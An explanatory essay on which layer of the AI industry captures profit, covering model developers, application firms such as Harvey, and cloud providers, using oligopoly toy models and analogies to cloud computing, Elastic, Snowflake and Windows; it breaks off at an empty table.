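# Who Captures the Value of AI: Model Developers or the Platforms and Applications Above Them

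## What it means for a layer of the AI industry to capture value

Value capture is the share of the benefit from a product that its seller keeps as profit. In AI, several companies stand between the raw inputs and the user, and they must divide the profit. Model developers, often called labs, train large AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Application firms sell finished products that run on models, often another company's. Cloud providers rent computers to both groups. Investors, economists and executives disagree about which of these groups will end up with the profit, and many of them argue by comparison with older technologies such as cloud computing, Windows, the iPhone and semiconductors.

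### The layers, and one purchase that runs through them

There is no official list of layers. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, stacks them as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026). *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, leaves out energy and makes training data a separate layer. A slightly different division works best for tracking where the money goes.

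The bottom layer of the AI industry is power and data centres, including electricity, land, cooling and buildings. The next layer is chips, which companies such as Nvidia design and companies such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture. Cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) fill data centres with those chips and rent out the computing capacity. The OECD lists chips, networking and energy as the inputs these providers depend on. Model developers use this capacity, or "compute", to train models and then to run them for customers, which engineers call inference. Application firms are the top layer.

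Suppose a law firm pays for a contract-review tool from Harvey, a legal software company. Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* puts Harvey's price at roughly $1,200 per lawyer per month, compared with an initial price of about $250 at its Swedish rival Legora, though both companies discount aggressively. A lawyer uploads a batch of contracts and asks which ones let the other side walk away after a merger. Harvey's software splits the job into requests and sends each one to a model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's model. For years those models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. The model's developer runs each request and bills Harvey by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. The developer uses some of that money to pay a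 cloud provider for machine time, and the cloud provider has already paid for the chips, the building and the power.

Each layer's price is the next layer's cost. The law firm pays Harvey by the seat, but Harvey pays for model use by the token, so its costs can rise quickly while its revenue stays the same. Harvey describes a review product that handles up to 10,000 documents at a time, so one lawyer with one seat can trigger thousands of model calls. Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* gives a cost of $5.92 for one task on Harvey's own legal benchmark, where a task means reading a client file and drafting a document from it. At that rate, about 200 tasks a month, or ten per working day, would use up the $1,200 monthly list price of a seat. This is only a rough estimate, because real jobs vary a lot and few customers pay list price.

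### Created, captured, and the two margins

Suppose a contract review is worth $500 to a law firm because that is what the lawyer's time would have cost. The layers of the AI industry together spend $10 on electricity, machine time and other inputs to produce the review, and the firm pays $50 for it. The review creates $490 of value, of which the firm keeps $450 and the layers share $40. If competition from a second vendor lowers the price to $15, each review still creates $490 of value, but the layers share only $5.

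People often confuse creating value with capturing it. At Davos in January 2026, Huang said the largest economic benefit from AI would come at the application layer, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. His claim is about where AI does useful work, and it could be right even if hospitals and banks keep nearly all of the benefit and the firms that sell them applications keep very little. Capital Gains' *Capital-Intensity, Value Creation, and Value Capture* gives the example of container shipping, which made fortunes in East Asian manufacturing and American retail but left shipowners with high capital costs and cyclical demand. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect AI to create an enormous amount of value but treat it as an open question whether the labs can keep even a small percentage.

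Profit can be measured as gross margin or operating margin. Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue. For an application firm, that direct cost is largely model use. Operating margin also subtracts costs that do not rise with each request, such as salaries, sales and research. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI earned a gross margin of about 30% on GPT-5 and an operating margin of about minus 5%, excluding research costs. Gross margin also depends on which costs accountants count as direct. The Information reports that some startups book part of their inference bill as marketing, which raises gross margin without changing the total loss.

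Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* puts the gross margins of AI application startups at 38% in 2025, while the best of the older subscription software companies could expect more than 80%. An AI application firm has to pay for every answer it gives a customer, whereas an extra customer costs a traditional software firm almost nothing to serve.

Revenue is an even weaker measure of who captures value. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Harvey has passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue and serves more than 3,000 customers. Yet its gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report with an unnamed source. Direct costs therefore rose from about 50 cents to $1.50 for each dollar of sales,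 as customers used the product more and Harvey paid for the extra use.

Harvey lacked pricing power in those months, which is the ability to hold a price above cost without losing customers to a rival. Pricing power is easy to misread from prices alone. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from the corporate-card company Ramp showing that the effective price firms pay per token fell 41% between March and September 2026. Model developers' gross margins could still have risen over that period. If a token that sold for 100 and cost 50 to serve now sells for 59 and costs 20, the gross margin has gone up from 50% to 66%. The price data don't show whether costs fell that fast.

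High sales volume does not make up for a thin margin either, at least at the scale of current investment. Narayanan and Kapur start from forecasts that companies will put $4–8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. If the industry had to recover that money in five years at a 5% net margin, it would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP.

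### Two layers with numbers

A simple textbook model shows what determines how a model developer and an application firm split the value. Demand for an AI application is P = 10 − Q, so nobody buys at a price of 10, and each price cut of 1 sells one more unit. Each unit uses one model call, which costs the developer 2 to serve. The application firm's only cost is the price it pays the developer for the call.

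In the first case, several developers sell identical calls to a single application firm and compete on price. The firm buys from the cheapest, so the developers undercut one another until price equals cost, which economists call Bertrand competition. A call therefore sells at 2, and the developers earn no profit. The application firm picks Q to maximise its own profit, (10 − Q − 2) × Q = 8Q − Q². This peaks at Q = 4, where the final price is 6 and the profit is (6 − 2) × 4 = 16.

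The result reverses when there is one developer and many interchangeable application firms. The application firms undercut one another until their price equals what they pay the developer for each call, so the developer faces the buyers' demand as if it sold to them directly. It has the same pricing problem that the single application firm had, so it charges 6, sells 4 and earns 16. The entire profit has moved from the application layer to the developer, although the technology and the buyers are the same.

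With one firm in each layer, the developer first sets a price w per call. The application firm then maximises (10 − Q − w) × Q, which gives Q = (10 − w)/2. The developer anticipates this and maximises (w − 2) × (10 − w)/2, so it sets w at 6. The application firm buys 2 calls and sells them at 8 each. The developer earns (6 − 2) × 2 = 8 and the application firm earns (8 − 6) × 2 = 4. Their total of 12 is less than the 16 a lone seller made before, and buyers pay more. Each firm adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result, which economists call double marginalisation. A single firm that owned both layers would treat the call as costing 2, charge 6 and earn 16.

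| Firms in each layer | Price of a call | Final price | Units sold | Developers' profit | Application firms' profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many developers, one application firm | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| One developer, many application firms | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| One of each | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| One integrated firm | – | 6 | 4 | 16 in total | – | 8 |
| Many of each | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

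The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid. In the bottom row, where both layers are competitive, AI creates the most value, 32, and its sellers capture none of it.

Profit goes to the layer with fewer substitutes, so a firm gains by entering the next layer or by bringing more competitors into it. In the case with one firm in each layer, the application firm is worth 4 on its own, but buying it would raise the developer's profit from 8 to 16, so the developer would gain at any price below 8. Launching an equally good rival application would have much the same effect as buying the existing one.

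The application firm can likewise make its own model. Suppose each call to that model would cost it 4, compared with the developer's cost of 2. The developer then cannot charge more than 4 per call. At that price the application firm buys 3 calls, sells them at 7 each and earns 9 instead of 4, while the developer's profit falls from 8 to 6. The application firm benefits from being able to run its own model even if it never does, provided that the model costs less to build than the 5 it gains.

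Something like this happened at Harvey. In August 2026 it released Tenet, which it made by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone with the hardware can download and run it. Harvey used about 150 Nvidia chips for two months, a small outlay for a company of its size. Its gross margin then turned positive again, though Constantin also credits other changes in how it uses AI. Anthropic told investors in a slide that Harvey still needs Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for its hardest tasks. If that is right, Harvey can replace only part of what it buys, and the price of the rest can stay high.

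Frost and colleagues find the same movement among much bigger companies. The large listed American AI firms each operated in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now operate in three or four. Possible reasons include avoiding a double markup and sharing costs across layers.

Integration has drawbacks too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a merger between a developer and the firm that deploys its model. The merged firm pays no internal licence fee, so it puts more effort into adapting the model to the job. But it also ties itself to that model, and loses out if a new entrant's model would have been cheaper to adapt. Two separate firms can avoid marking up the price twice if the developer sells model calls at cost and charges a flat fee for access. OpenAI and Anthropic now bill enterprises a base subscription plus usage, which follows this structure, but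 it avoids the double markup only when the usage price is close to cost.

### Four questions for any layer

The toy model takes the number of firms as given and assumes that buyers switch for free. Real industries differ on both counts. The comparisons with cloud computing, Windows and other cases depend on four questions.

How much value a layer captures depends as much on how its firms compete as on how many firms can supply it. Under Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. If the example has three developers and many application firms above them, the developers earn nothing when they compete on price. When they compete on quantity, each supplies 2 calls, the price is 4, and together they earn 12 of the 16 that a monopolist would. Three is realistic, since Narayanan and Kapur count OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the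 companies that have stayed at the frontier, meaning the highest capability available at the time. They think price competition describes the market better, because buyers see the models as close to interchangeable.

A layer's ability to capture value depends partly on what it costs customers to switch suppliers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a market with a single developer that sells API access to application firms and also competes with them. The actual industry has several developers, but the paper argues that an application firm that has designed its product around one model's features may in practice have only one supplier. It also acknowledges that routing software, which sends each request to whichever model the customer prefers, may reduce this dependence over time. Narayanan and Kapur think the cost of switching between bare models is already minimal, but expect it to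 rise once a customer has stored its documents, workflows and a long history of use in a lab's own product.

A layer's share of the value depends partly on whether it deals directly with the final customer. In the example with one firm in each layer, the developer earned 8 and the application firm 4 because the developer named its price first. If the application firm commits to its markup first, the same algebra gives it 8 and the developer 4. A firm that holds the customer's contract is often in a position to do that. Harvey's customers, for example, bought its product, and Harvey can change the model underneath it. Application firms can also contribute what the developer lacks. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes them as adding specialist data and expertise to a model that both sides adapt together. But developers also have their own final customers, and ChatGPT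 has long brought OpenAI more revenue than its API has.

Profit also depends on what is scarce. If developers cannot get enough compute to serve everyone, a firm gains nothing by undercutting a rival, because it has no capacity for the new customers. Prices then stay above cost even when products are identical. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects compute scarcity to keep the labs' gross margins high, while Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage will pass as companies build more data centres and models get more efficient. Huang calls energy the binding constraint. If he is right, some of the profit should go to whoever has power to sell.

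These questions matter most when someone argues by analogy, because the same analogy can support opposite predictions. For example, someone might say that AI will turn out like Windows, a platform (a product on which other firms build or sell, on the owner's terms) whose owner did very well. If the model developer is like Microsoft and the application firms are like the companies that wrote software for Windows, the developer earns the 16. But if the developer is like one of those software companies, with its model inside someone else's office suite or cloud catalogue, the platform's owner picks among several similar models and the developer earns nothing.

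Published accounts of legal AI differ on which company is the platform. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) treats the labs as landlords who collect rent from Harvey and Legora and also want their business. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, an essay from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, treats Harvey itself as the platform, with an ecosystem forming around it. Anthropic can be seen as either a platform or a company that depends on one, because it supplies the models that legal software firms build on and rents much of its computing from companies that sell competing AI products. Calling it "the platform" requires showing that its customers have fewer alternatives than it does.

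## Cloud computing: a few large firms with high entry costs

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pointed to cloud computing when an interviewer asked how AI labs will ever make a profit. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold most of the cloud market, and they earn good margins even though their servers do much the same job. Amodei expects the market for models to develop similarly. But cloud providers have also long hosted other companies' software while keeping the customer relationship for themselves, which supports a more pessimistic forecast for model developers.

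### What the clouds earn

Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an operating margin of about 39%. AWS accounted for 23% of Amazon's sales that quarter but 63% of its operating income. Its margin was also high in the third quarters of the two previous years. Retail Dive reported a margin above 38% in 2024, and in 2025 it was about 35%, when Amazon (2025) reported AWS sales of $33.0 billion.

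Google Cloud took much longer to become profitable. It lost $5.6 billion in 2020 and first reported a quarterly operating profit in 2023, fifteen years after Google launched its first cloud product. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and its operating margin had risen to 36.2%, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Its operating income a year earlier was $3.59 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which works out to a margin of roughly 24%. Microsoft has not usually published a separate operating profit for its cloud service, Azure.

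Both figures cover more than server rental. Google Cloud includes office software, and it now sells complete systems built around Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) describes those sales as "a meaningful contributor" to its growth. The AWS figure combines AI with older services. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AI margins are improving fast and are higher than the core business's were at a similar age (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That suggests they are still below what the core business earns today.

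Operating margins also depend on how long the equipment lasts. A cloud provider that buys $60 billion of servers and expects them to last six years counts $10 billion a year as a cost. If faster chips make those servers obsolete in three years, the true cost was $20 billion a year and the profits reported in the early years were overstated. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development as a reason.

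Meanwhile, the firms spend the cash up front. Amazon's free cash flow, its operating cash flow minus spending on property and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, had free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone. A 39% margin is therefore good evidence that customers pay well above the cloud's running cost, but much weaker evidence of what current construction will return.

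### Why the margins held

The first barrier for a newcomer is money. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, though that total includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, and raised $84.8 billion by selling shares to help pay for it. Its latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

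A newcomer could rent capacity instead of building it, but then the owners of the buildings and chips earn the return on them. Jassy claims that a cloud provider that rents capacity from "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, has an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than one with long leases on data centres. Taking 35 points off AWS's margin leaves about 4%. Jassy was criticising competitors when he gave this figure, so it is a rough guide at best.

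High capital needs keep new firms out of cloud computing, but they don't stop existing providers from undercutting one another. Narayanan and Kapur say the providers escaped thin margins through managed services, fees for moving data out, and committed-spend agreements.

A managed service is software that the cloud provider runs for the customer. A company that rents a bare server can install a free database and run the same one on any provider's machines. If it instead uses DynamoDB, a database that Amazon offers only on AWS, Amazon's engineers handle the backups, repairs and growth. But the company's programs must then use commands specific to DynamoDB, and moving to Google means rewriting and retesting all the code that sends them. Another managed service, Lambda, runs customers' code without their having to manage a server, and brings AWS more than $1 billion a year. These services run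 on ordinary hardware, but no other cloud sells them in quite the same form.

Cloud providers charge egress fees when customers move data out, which makes it more expensive to analyze stored files on another firm's machines. Putting data into AWS is free, but taking it out has long cost about 9 cents a gigabyte at list price, with discounts for volume. A company that keeps 100 terabytes on AWS and has another firm's machines read all of it once a month would pay close to $8,000 each time, so it is cheaper to buy the analysis from Amazon as well. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dropped the fee for customers who leave altogether, as a European law on switching providers was about to take effect, but customers that use two clouds side by side generally still pay it.

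Under a committed-spend agreement, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount. Suppose a company has promised AWS $10 million a year, and a rival offers to do half of the work for $4 million instead of $5 million. If the company accepts, it still owes AWS the full $10 million, so its total bill rises by 40% to $14 million. The rival's 20% price cut would not save the company money until the agreement ends.

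Customers have signed many of these contracts. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, put AWS's backlog of contracted future spending at $578 billion in October 2026. That is about three years of sales at the current rate. Capital Brief put Google Cloud's backlog at over $460 billion early in the year, nearly six years of sales at the rate at that time.

All this seems to have given the large firms more than a normal return on their large investments. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded after a cloud market inquiry that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. It counted egress fees and the technical difficulty of switching among the obstacles to competition.

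### Amodei's argument

Amodei thinks the business of frontier models resembles cloud computing, a comparison he made to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A new cloud company has to put up perhaps $100 billion and bet that it can learn everything the existing firms already know how to do. Even if the bet succeeds, the added competition lowers prices, so the newcomer earns less than the incumbents were earning when it decided to enter.

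Amodei expects AI to end up with about as many firms as cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four" by his count. He doesn't expect a monopoly, because monopolies such as Facebook's usually come from network effects, where each user joins because the others are there. Industries with high entry costs but no network effects tend to end up with a handful of firms.

Amodei then argues that models differ from one another more than clouds do. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different things, including different types of coding. If a few firms selling nearly identical products can earn a decent margin, a few firms selling distinct products should do at least as well. He concludes that "margins are not astronomical, but they're not zero."

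The claim that entry costs are high seems right for the very best models but weaker for the models just behind them. Amazon's catalogue already includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai, and Google makes its own models. Whether the later entrants are real competitors depends on how many customers need the best model available. A hospital that wants to summarise appointment letters, for example, probably doesn't need it.

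The claim about differences is harder to judge, because users may well notice that two models write differently and still pick the cheaper one. The useful measure of pricing power is how many customers a developer loses when it charges 10% more than its rivals. Narayanan and Kapur expect it to lose many, at least among customers who buy only model calls.

Amodei's description of the cloud as "very undifferentiated" is the weakest part of the analogy. It fits the servers, but DynamoDB, egress fees and three-year contracts all keep customers from choosing a provider on servers alone. If the clouds earned 39% on interchangeable products simply because there are few of them, three or four labs could expect something similar. If they earned it because leaving is expensive, having few competitors isn't enough, and the labs will have to build their own switching costs.

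Patel also objected that three leading labs already exist and they lose money. Amodei replied that they already earn good gross margins and the losses come from spending on the next, much larger model.

Amodei also offered the counter-argument that if AI models learn to build AI models, the ability to make them could spread everywhere and entry would become cheap. He thinks this would turn the whole economy, including AI, into a commodity business, but only far in the future. Patel has a similar worry that could come true sooner. AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intelligence, which AI itself will make abundant, and research ideas already spread between labs faster than almost any other technology spreads. A lab's lead could therefore shrink to a few months even if the rest of the economy isn't automated.

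### The Cournot calculation

Amodei models the few-firm outcome as a Cournot equilibrium, where firms compete on quantity. In the earlier example, demand is P = 10 − Q and each model call costs 2. If a developer supplies q calls and its rivals supply R in total, its profit is (10 − R − q − 2) × q, or (8 − R − q) × q, which is largest at q = (8 − R)/2.

With three identical developers, R is 2q. Solving gives 2 calls each and a price of 4, as before, so the gross margin is 50%. With four developers, R is 3q and each supplies 1.6 calls. The total is 6.4, the price is 3.6 and the margin is 44%. With n developers, each supplies q = 8/(n + 1) calls.

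| Developers | Calls from each | Price | Gross margin | Profit of each, before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 67% | 16 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 57% | 7.11 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 44% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 40% | 1.78 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 2.89 | 31% | 0.79 |
| 2 or more, competing on price | – | 2 | 0% | 0 |

The margin falls slowly as firms enter, so in this model Amodei's argument doesn't depend on the exact number of developers. With eight, the margin would still be 31%. The bigger threat is a switch from competing on quantity to competing on price, which would take the margin to zero even with only two developers.

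The final column takes the entry cost into account. Suppose that training a competitive model costs 2.5 in these units, however many calls the developer then sells. Four developers can each cover that cost, because each earns 2.56. A fifth would reduce everyone's earnings to 1.78, so it stays out. The entry cost limits the industry to four firms, as Amodei's argument requires, but it also uses up nearly everything they earn. Each developer has a gross margin of 44% but a final profit of only 0.06 on sales of 5.76, or about 1%, so "not zero" may hold for the gross margin but only barely for the profit.

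The 50% margin also depends on the demand curve. Under Cournot competition, the gross margin equals 1 divided by the product of the number of firms and the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%). In the three-firm example the elasticity is two thirds, so the margin is 1/(3 × 2/3), or 50%. If the elasticity were 2, the margin with three firms would be 17%. Narayanan and Kapur think cheaper tokens might attract enough new use to raise total spending on them. That would require an elasticity above 1, which would put the margin for three Cournot firms below a third.

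### Capacity first, prices second

Developers post a price per token and serve whoever turns up, rather than announcing quantities. In *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (1983), the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that firms competing on price can still reach the Cournot result instead of a margin of zero. In their model, two firms first pay to build capacity, then see what the other has built, and then set prices. The outcome is the Cournot price.

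The same reasoning works with three developers. Suppose the cost of 2 per call consists of 1.5 for chips and buildings, paid in advance, and 0.5 for running them. Each developer has built capacity for 2 calls, and the price is 4. A developer that cuts its price to 3.9 attracts more customers but has no machines to serve them, so it sells the same 2 calls for less money. A developer that raises its price to 5 gets only the customers its rivals couldn't serve and sells 1 call, which earns it 4.5 after running costs instead of 7. So no developer gains by changing its price. Building more at the start wouldn't have helped either, because a developer with capacity for 2.5 calls would have pushed the price down to 3.5 and earned 3.75 after all costs instead of 4.

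So Amodei's conclusion holds only if developers commit to a limited amount of compute before they compete on price. This is roughly the order in which things happen. Amodei says that a lab decides how much compute to buy before it knows the demand, and that too large a contract could bankrupt it if demand came just one year late. A lab also can't easily get more compute at short notice. According to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026), Jassy has said that AWS capacity is booked for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027, and Amazon is already planning around very large deals that run into 2029.

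The limit is much softer than in the theory, though. A lab contracts for chips but sells tokens, and better software can get more tokens out of the same chips. A lab also uses much of its compute for training. In an illustration Amodei gave to Patel, half of the compute trains new models and half serves customers. Such a lab could double its sales by pausing training, so it could meet the extra demand from a price cut, but its next model would be later or weaker. Labs can also rent chips from neoclouds on short terms when chips are available.

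Kreps and Scheinkman also assumed that when the cheapest firm runs out of capacity, it has served the customers who value the product most. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1986 that under other plausible rules about who gets served first, firms tend to build more capacity and compete harder than Cournot's model predicts. On balance, multi-year compute contracts meet the condition fairly well while compute is short. They keep prices up because nobody has much spare compute, and that can change before the contracts end.

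### When capacity exceeds demand

If the three developers still have capacity for 2 calls each, but buyers want two fewer calls at every price than the developers expected, demand is P = 8 − Q and the developers roughly break even. If buyers want six fewer calls, demand is P = 4 − Q, and any two developers can serve the whole market. Each developer can then take customers from the others by cutting its price, because it has spare capacity to serve them. The price falls to the running cost of 0.5, and each developer loses the 3 it spent on capacity.

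A long contract makes this worse when compute is plentiful. A lab that must pay for its machines whether or not it uses them saves almost nothing by leaving them idle, so it has a reason to sell tokens at nearly any price. The same contract had kept the lab from expanding earlier, when compute was scarce.

Amodei gives an example with the same structure in dollars. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half to train models, so its profit is $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, revenue is $75 billion. Serving them takes $25 billion of compute, but the lab still pays $100 billion and loses $25 billion.

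Amodei expects a lab with spare compute to use it for research, which would keep it off the market and help to prevent a price war. But the lab would still have to pay for that compute, and if it is short of cash, it has to find paying customers for at least some of it.

Amodei estimated that the industry was building roughly 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026, and that this was tripling each year and might reach 300 gigawatts in 2029. He put the cost at about $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, which comes to $3–4.5 trillion a year for 300 gigawatts. Demand has to grow nearly as fast as capacity for capacity to stay scarce, and so far it has. Jassy says that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. But Amodei's theory and Narayanan and Kapur's more pessimistic one both predict healthy margins during a shortage, so today's margins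 don't show which is right.

### Model developers as suppliers to the clouds

Amodei compares the labs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but they could equally be like the software companies whose products those three resell.

AWS's Bedrock service lets customers use models from many developers through their AWS accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon added models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, and Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier. Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as big as EC2, the server rental business behind AWS's early growth. He expects that within two or three years, six to eight models will each be able to handle at least 95% of workloads, and that most customers will use several.

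With six to eight firms, the Cournot margin would be 31% to 36%. A catalogue probably pushes it lower, because it offers rival models under one contract and makes it easier to switch between them, for example from Claude to GPT. Leaving AWS remains as costly as before, because the customer's data is cheap to use there and expensive to move. Where model calls count towards a committed-spend agreement, the customer has another reason to buy them through AWS.

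Jassy has an obvious interest in saying that no single model will win, since Amazon sells a catalogue of models. But Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and booked a $9.5 billion gain on that investment in one quarter of 2025, so it also benefits if models are valuable.

Software suppliers worry about what happened to Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies use to look through their own documents and records. Shay Banon released it in 2010 under an open-source licence that let anyone copy, change and sell it. He co-founded a company, now called Elastic, that made money by selling extra features and, later, a hosted version. In 2015 Amazon launched its own hosted version, the Amazon Elasticsearch Service, which the licence allowed it to do without paying Elastic. AWS customers could switch the service on from their existing accounts. In 2019 Amazon also released free versions of some of the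 features that Elastic charged for, including security controls.

Elastic sued Amazon that year over its use of the Elasticsearch name. In January 2021 Elastic announced a change of licence, so that nobody could sell later versions as a hosted service on the old terms. Amazon took the last version under the old licence, developed it separately as OpenSearch and moved its service to that. The two companies settled the trademark case in 2022, and Amazon stopped using the Elasticsearch name for its service. Elastic survived, with sales of about $1.5 billion in the year to April 2025 and a small operating loss. But it couldn't break customers' habit of buying search from Amazon, and the licence change gave Amazon a reason to build a permanent competitor.

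Snowflake did much better while renting the same machines. It sells a data warehouse, a database for analysing very large amounts of business data, and runs it on capacity rented from AWS, Microsoft and Google, which all sell data warehouses of their own. In the year to January 2025, Snowflake had sales of $3.6 billion and kept roughly 70% of its product revenue after direct costs, a large part of which were payments to those three companies. Renting from competitors therefore didn't prevent a high gross margin. But Snowflake has yet to make an operating profit, and its operating loss that year was about $1.5 billion because it spent heavily on staff, sales and research.

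Part of the difference is that Snowflake never published its code, so Amazon could compete with it but couldn't run its software. Snowflake also bills its customers directly, looks after their data, and works the same way on all three clouds, so a customer afraid of depending on Amazon has a reason to choose it over Amazon's own data warehouse. Amazon earns hosting fees whenever Snowflake wins a customer on AWS, which makes Snowflake's success more acceptable to Amazon.

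Open-weight developers such as Moonshot are in a similar position to Elastic. A cloud provider can download the model and host it, and whether it owes the developer anything depends on the licence. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models private, so their position is closer to Snowflake's. A cloud provider that wants to replace them needs a different model of similar quality, whereas OpenSearch began as an exact copy of the Elastic product it replaced. But when the labs sell through Bedrock, they lack some of the protection Snowflake had, because the cloud provider has the customer's account and data. In Anthropic's case, the provider also takes a fee.

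In 2026, Amazon began a public preview of Bedrock Managed Agents, a service that helps businesses build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). OpenAI supplies the technology and Amazon sells the managed service. If customers build their work around the agents, the difficulty of switching could benefit either company, depending on how much of the product would still work with another developer's model.

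The labs have some leverage because they can sell through several clouds. Bishop notes that Amazon began offering OpenAI's models on Bedrock a day after Microsoft's exclusive rights ended. That gave Amazon's customers another model and OpenAI a second large reseller. A developer whose model has no good substitute can make the cloud providers compete for it, since none wants to be the only one without it.

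### What each comparison predicts

If model developers are like cloud providers, the price of a frontier model call should stay well above its running cost even after the compute shortage ends. The three or four leading developers should have similar gross margins, and another strong competitor should lower those margins by only a few points. Developers would have pricing power as a group, because each knows it would hurt itself by flooding the market. They could still spend much of their gross profit on training. This forecast will be wrong if developers end up with more compute than they can sell and cut prices to use the excess.

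If model developers are like suppliers to the clouds, a developer's pricing power depends on how far its model is ahead of the next one in the catalogue. Margins would be high on tasks that only one model can do, and would fall on each task as other models become able to do it. Open-weight models would bring the price close to the cost of hosting. The clouds would keep their margins because customers would switch models without switching clouds. Developers that sell directly to customers and store those customers' work would do better than developers that rely on a catalogue, as Snowflake did better than Elastic. This forecast fails if customers care more about the model than the cloud and move their data to wherever the model they want is available.

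## Windows: control of users and developers

People who compare AI with cloud computing expect a few similar firms to share one market, while those who compare it with Windows expect one company to own the product that everyone else has to build for. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argued in October 2025 that OpenAI was trying to become that company. Microsoft also has a claim to the role, and its chief executive says model developers may not keep much of the profit.

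### How IBM lost the PC

In 1980, IBM wanted a personal computer quickly because corporate IT departments were asking for one. Thompson says IBM had a better processor and operating system in development but chose what it could get sooner. Intel had a processor for sale, and a small company called Microsoft promised an operating system, DOS, within six months. An operating system is the software that a computer's other programs run on, and a program written for one system won't run on another without changes.

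IBM didn't want to depend on a single chip supplier, so it made Intel license its processor to a second manufacturer, AMD. Intel agreed because IBM's customers would bring it enormous sales. IBM didn't require a second supplier for the operating system, and it let Microsoft sell DOS to other computer makers. Thompson argues that IBM didn't see how programs would tie customers to DOS because hardly any independent software existed yet.

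Compaq began selling an IBM-compatible computer in 1983, and many other firms followed. Their machines ran the same programs as IBM's, so buyers could choose the cheapest. IBM's customers cared about their programs, which needed DOS, and later Windows, but not a computer made by IBM.

Microsoft's lead then reinforced itself, because developers wrote for the system with the most users and users chose the system with the most programs. Suppose one operating system has 9 million users and its rival has 1 million. A program earns its developer 50 cents per user, and costs $2 million to write for the first system and another $1 million to adapt for the second. The developer would make $2.5 million on the first system but lose $500,000 on the second, so users of the smaller system don't get the program. If adapting it cost only $100,000, the developer would serve both, and the larger system would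 lose this advantage.

IBM later struggled to attract developers and users to its own operating system, OS/2. In his 1999 findings in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson wrote that OS/2 peaked at about 2,500 programs and 10% of the market, although IBM had spent tens of millions of dollars on attracting developers. Windows had more than 70,000 programs. Microsoft could also set prices in a way that few companies with a close competitor could. Jackson wrote that it could have charged $49 for the upgrade to Windows 98, but charged $89 because an internal study found that price would bring in the most revenue.

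The companies' annual reports show where the money went at the height of the PC era.

| Company and year | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
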